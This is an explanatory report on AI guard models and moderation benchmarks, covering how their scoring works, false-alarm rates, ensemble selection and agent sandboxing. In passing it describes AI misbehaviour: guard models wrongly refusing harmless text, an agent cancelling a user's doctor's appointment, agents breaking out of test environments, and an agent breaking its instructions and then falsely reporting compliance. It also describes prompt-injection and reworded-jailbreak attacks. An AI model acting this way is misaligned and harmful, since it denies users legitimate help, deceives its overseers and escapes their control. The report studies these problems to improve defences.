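| ToxicChat (F1) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Aegis test set (F1) | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (accuracy) | 87% | 100% | 98% |

The defensive version scored 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, but all 100 prompts in that test are unsafe, so a model that blocked everything would get the same score. The permissive version missed two of the prompts. On OpenAI's set, which has many borderline items, the defensive version did worse than the Llama Guard model it started from.

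The defensive version's lead on the Aegis test set may be largely a result of the scoring. The set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 ambiguous ones. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, report, citing Parisien, that the Aegis evaluation always counted ambiguous items as unsafe. That makes 787 items a model should flag. Now suppose a permissive model flags the 639 clearly unsafe items and nothing else, just as its developer intended:

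- Precision = 639/639 = 1.00
- Recall = 639/787 = 0.81
- F1 = 2 × 1.00 × 0.81 / (1.00 + 0.81) = 0.90

This model loses 0.10 even though it classifies every item as intended. The actual gap between the two versions is 0.09, so the scoring rule could account for all of it. If the ambiguous items counted as safe, a perfect defensive model would instead be the one scoring 0.90.

The precision-recall curves also suggest that the two versions differ mainly in their cut-off between safe and unsafe content. The area under the curve is 0.941 for both on the Aegis set, and 0.844 and 0.847 on OpenAI's. A developer with access to the model's probability scores might therefore get much the same effect with one model by moving the cut-off.

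Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the ambiguous items. Their 67-million-parameter classifier then scored 0.89, the same as NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model on the full set. The comparison isn't fair, since the removed items were the hardest, but it suggests that a very small model can handle the clear cases.

For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues tested only the permissive mapping and left the defensive one for future work. A bank or a school therefore can't use the newer results to estimate how much harmless conversation the stricter setting would block. If the Aegis 2.0 test set also uses the permissive mapping, it puts stricter guard models from other companies at a disadvantage.

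### False alarms on harmless text

*LLM Safety Overview* gives two main causes of overrefusal. Safety training may come last and consist mostly of unsafe requests, or the safe examples may use such different words from the unsafe ones that the model learns to react to particular words. The slides suggest taking unsafe examples and changing as few words as possible to make them safe. The Aegis 2.0 team listed a similar idea among its possible improvements.

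Some recent guard models still flag harmless prompts because of the words they contain. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attempts to hijack a chatbot. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the rate rose from 0% to 3.54%. The samples are small (3.54% is four prompts), but WildGuard also raised more false alarms as the number of suspicious words grew. Google's ShieldGemma raised no false alarms.

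A reasoning model from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Those prompts were chosen to cause mistakes, so the rate on everyday conversation should be lower.

Singh and colleagues found an average false-alarm rate of 3% on harmless images, mostly from scanned forms and other documents, which can look like private information. These errors would be a minor nuisance for a game company but a serious problem for an insurer whose customers upload forms all day.

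A guardrail's accuracy can also vary by language. On one multilingual test, the same model's F1 for prompts ranged from 0.846 in English to 0.781 in Thai, although these scores don't separate false alarms from missed violations. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, describes work at Mozilla on chatbots that advise refugees. Her team wrote the same policies in English and Farsi, and the guardrails' scores differed between the two versions. Translating a policy therefore doesn't ensure that it works the same way, so a company would need to test it in every language it serves.

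Some of the rules in that project depended on facts that could not be checked from the text alone, such as whether an aid organisation exists or a law is still in force. The guardrails often approved answers they could not verify. The team then gave the judging models tools such as web search. In a session with 35 participants, 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, but in one case a search turned up a factual error that the model without tools had missed.

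The Bluesky study gives the best idea of false alarms in ordinary traffic, where most text is harmless. Majumdar and colleagues judged 27 of 1,000 random posts unsafe. Given the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless ones. These false alarms were only 1.5% of the harmless posts but nearly half of everything the model flagged. Bluesky's own system raised no false alarms on these posts but missed 88% of the violations. General-purpose models flagged far too much when given only the categories' names and short descriptions. Adding detailed rules and exceptions cut the number of flags roughly in half.

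## Content moderation alongside alignment

A developer can filter a chatbot's harmful answers or train the chatbot not to write them. In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues treated these as separate strategies and wrote that content moderation "indirectly intersects with Alignment".

Ghosh and her colleagues wrote that alignment training takes enormous resources, requires developers to specify harmful content beforehand, and produces models that users can still get to misbehave. Guard models take fewer resources to change. The team trained its versions of Llama Guard on 11,000 examples with a single eight-GPU machine, adjusting only a small set of added weights. A company that rents its main model from another firm may be unable to retrain that model, but it can still put a guard model in front of it.

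The other two complaints also apply to guard models. Someone has to write the list of harm categories. A developer can edit that list in minutes, but the tests on custom policies suggest that the guard model may not follow the new version. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that guard models can also be fooled.

The case for using both methods depends on whether they fail on different requests. Suppose the main model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the guard model fails to flag 10% of harmful requests. If the failures are unrelated, only 0.5% succeed. If the guard model misses every request that the main model complies with, 5% succeed and the guard model adds nothing. The real rate is probably between these two, since many guard models are built from the same kind of general-purpose model as the chatbot.

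Ghosh and colleagues also used the Aegis data in alignment training. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a mix of instruction-following data, with and without the Aegis data, and compared the two versions on MT-Bench, which grades answers to two-turn questions out of 10. The model scored 6.73 without the Aegis data and 6.83 with it. More than half of the gain came from science and technology questions, so it may well be noise. The result supports the claim in the abstract that the data did not make the model less helpful. In the appendix, they go further and say that the test demonstrates the feasibility of making a model safer without impairing its general abilities. But MT-Bench measures helpfulness, and they reported no safety scores for the two versions.

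### What checks outside the model can do

The 2025 tutorial *LLM Safety Overview* makes a fuller case for checks outside the model. It lists four points where developers can intervene: the training data, alignment, the prompt, and checks on inputs and outputs. Early changes influence the model most, while later ones are easier and cheaper. According to the tutorial, alignment is often shallow because a model learns to recognize the surface pattern of harmful requests without understanding the intent behind them. The model may then refuse a request in one format and comply with it in another.

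This is a good reason to want a second check, but ASPro's reworded prompts exposed much the same weakness in guard models.

A better argument is that some problems arise only when the application is running. If a chatbot answers from a web page it has just fetched, only a check at that moment can compare the answer with the page. The tutorial also describes a customer-service chatbot that stores order histories and reads customers' comments. Training the language model can't reliably enforce rules about who may see which customer's records.

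For bias, the tutorial favors alignment over guardrails and recommends balancing the alignment data. One picture of a white male chief executive is weak evidence of bias, but ten such pictures in response to a request for ten executives would be strong evidence. A guardrail that checks one answer at a time misses this pattern, and "correcting" each answer can create an explicit bias in the other direction.

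The word "alignment" doesn't have a consistent meaning, even within the tutorial. In their introduction, Rebedea and colleagues list safety classifiers as one level of "safety alignment", alongside training and methods that steer a model while it writes. A guard model is part of alignment in that broad sense, but in the 2024 paper the word refers only to training.

### Choosing a guard model after deployment

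A company can't know in advance which guard model will suit its users, and the best choice may change. The ensemble in the 2024 paper is meant to find out from feedback. Every guard model starts with a weight of 1. For each message, the algorithm collects a verdict from every model, draws one model at random with chances proportional to the weights, and uses its verdict. When feedback arrives, the algorithm reduces each model's weight according to that model's own loss:

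new weight = old weight × exp(−learning rate × loss)

The team used a learning rate of 0.05. If each wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1, three models with different records would stand like this:

| Errors so far | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 31% |
| 20 | 0.37 | 19% |

The algorithm reduces a poor model's share of decisions slowly. After 20 errors, the worst model still decides nearly a fifth of messages, although a model 100 errors behind the leader would decide fewer than 1%.

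It is equally slow to abandon a leader that starts to fail, because a rival has to make up its whole deficit before the two are equally likely to be chosen. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tried a second version that adds random amounts to the weights and switches more readily. (The formula they print adds the same constant to every weight, so it doesn't match their description.)

Regret is the ensemble's extra loss compared with the best single guard model. Its theoretical limit only doubles when the number of messages quadruples, and going from three models to nine raises it by only about 41%.

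But the feedback determines which guard model counts as best, so the limit doesn't guarantee safety. If reviewers wrongly approve a harmful message, the system gives less weight to the guard models that flagged it.

The company also chooses how to measure loss. For example, it could count a missed threat as five times worse than a false alarm. Since the ensemble includes the permissive and defensive versions of Llama Guard, feedback would then gradually determine how strict the system is. That could be useful to a company that doesn't know how strict to be but can recognize a bad decision.

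To test the algorithm, Ghosh and colleagues fed it OpenAI's moderation test set one prompt at a time, with GPT-4 providing the feedback. The ensemble performed nearly as well as the best guard model. Ghosh and colleagues call an automated judge "less ideal" than compliance staff because it raises privacy concerns, makes mistakes and may not follow a company's own policy. Because GPT-4 provided the feedback, the experiment shows that the algorithm can find the guard model that agrees best with GPT-4, but a company willing to send every message to GPT-4 could use GPT-4's verdicts directly.

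To reduce the amount of feedback needed, they alternate short adaptation phases with much longer phases in which the chosen model runs without feedback. If a company's staff labelled 500 messages and the chosen model then handled the next 20,000, staff would review about 2.4% of the traffic. The company could also replace weak guard models without changing the main model. But the weights don't change during the long phase, so a new kind of attack could keep working until someone monitoring the system noticed.

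### Grading the whole system

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, tests a system's answers regardless of the methods its developers used to make it safe. Ghosh is one of five contacts for correspondence on the benchmark's paper. The official test has 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each hazard category. The evaluator finds the percentage of answers that break the rules, and the grade depends mostly on how this compares with a reference score. The reference score is the worse of the scores from two systems, the best-scoring ones with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters.

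If the reference system broke the rules in 2% of its answers, the grades would be:

| Share of answers that break the rules | Grade |
|---|---|
| 0.1% or less | Excellent |
| Up to 1% | Very Good |
| Between 1% and 3% | Good |
| From 3% to just under 6% | Fair |
| 6% or more | Poor |

A badly aligned model behind a good filter can get the same grade as a well-aligned model. That is reasonable for a buyer who will use the whole system, but a developer can learn little from the grade about what would happen if the filter failed.

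Ghosh and colleagues considered Aegis and several other guard models for the evaluator. MLCommons keeps the final selection secret because a developer could otherwise use the same ensemble as a filter and get a perfect score "despite being less than perfectly safe". A chatbot that refused everything would probably also get the top grade, since all the prompts are meant to elicit harmful answers and the test doesn't measure overrefusal.

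The grades are also uncertain. The designers built the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags acceptable answers. A system's margin of error can span several grades. The test covers only single exchanges, and its simulated users know at most the basics of getting around safety measures. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert attacker would get unsafe answers substantially more often. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports many more ways for the benchmark to mislead people, discovered in the following months.

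### Text, actions and aims

An agent, a system in which a language model plans tasks and uses tools, can do harm without writing anything objectionable. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that is asked to plan a user's day efficiently and cancels a doctor's appointment to make more time for work. The cancellation falls outside what a guard model for violence or hate checks for.

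Ghosh is the main author of this paper too, with colleagues from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. They argue that safety depends on how the models, tools, memory and data work together, and that "static guardrails will often be insufficient". They recommend testing an agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment), finding its weakest points and adding defences there. These defences include limiting what each tool may do, checking the details of each tool call, scanning retrieved documents, and asking a person before any irreversible step. They still include guard models, but in a smaller role than in the Aegis papers.

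The team tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which writes reports from documents and web searches. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average risk from malicious text planted in its sources fell from 0.38 in the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. The risk from harmful user requests barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.44. Scores in the content safety tests stayed around 0.6. The researchers concluded that the model's alignment did not carry over well to its work inside the agent. These results are fairly direct evidence for adding a check outside the model.

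In a second experiment, they added safety rules to the prompts and a small guard model at the final stage. Successful attacks fell from 24.0% to 3.7% of 2,200 runs. The guard model was Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, so the result doesn't show how well Aegis would work, and the figures don't separate the guard model's effect from that of the prompt rules. The labels are also unreliable, since the three models the team considered as judges agreed only 66% of the time. The researchers say the defences caused little loss in task completion, but they did not measure usefulness in the first experiment.

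Both experiments still mainly tested what the assistant wrote. Its tools could only search and read, which limited the harm it could do through actions. Ghosh and colleagues also say that their measures can't yet detect misaligned goals or deception. Content labels won't reveal them either. An agent can break its instructions and then report that it followed them, and a guard model may correctly find no harmful content in that report. Detecting the lie requires a record of what the agent did. Alignment work is needed to prevent it. The team wants future measures to detect when an agent is pursuing a goal the user didn't intend, even if each output looks harmless.

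NVIDIA's wider approach to agents relies less on judging text. In September 2026, NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform after several AI companies reported that agents had broken out of test environments. Ghosh did not write the announcement, so it is evidence of the company's position and not of hers. NVIDIA (2026) argues that "Agent safety requires independent security controls" and compares them to web browsers, which became safer by isolating each page instead of trusting its code. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* that the company thinks agents can too easily get around guardrails in the application layer, which is where guard models usually work.

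The platform runs agents in a sandbox called OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the software denies access by default and checks outgoing requests against a policy, which can let an agent read from a service but not change it. It also keeps real passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. OpenShell enforces the policy outside the agent's process, where the model's output can't influence enforcement. A second component, Sentry, monitors agents from separate NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this design, though the platform's software is free and OpenShell also runs on other companies' processors.

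These controls could stop the planning agent from cancelling appointments, whatever its reason. But if cancelling appointments is part of its job, a permission rule may not stop it from cancelling the wrong one. An agent allowed to send email can also send an abusive message, which a guard model might catch. NVIDIA still expects companies to use classifiers for agents. In December 2026, it promoted faster hardware for security products whose models "classify and govern agent behavior".
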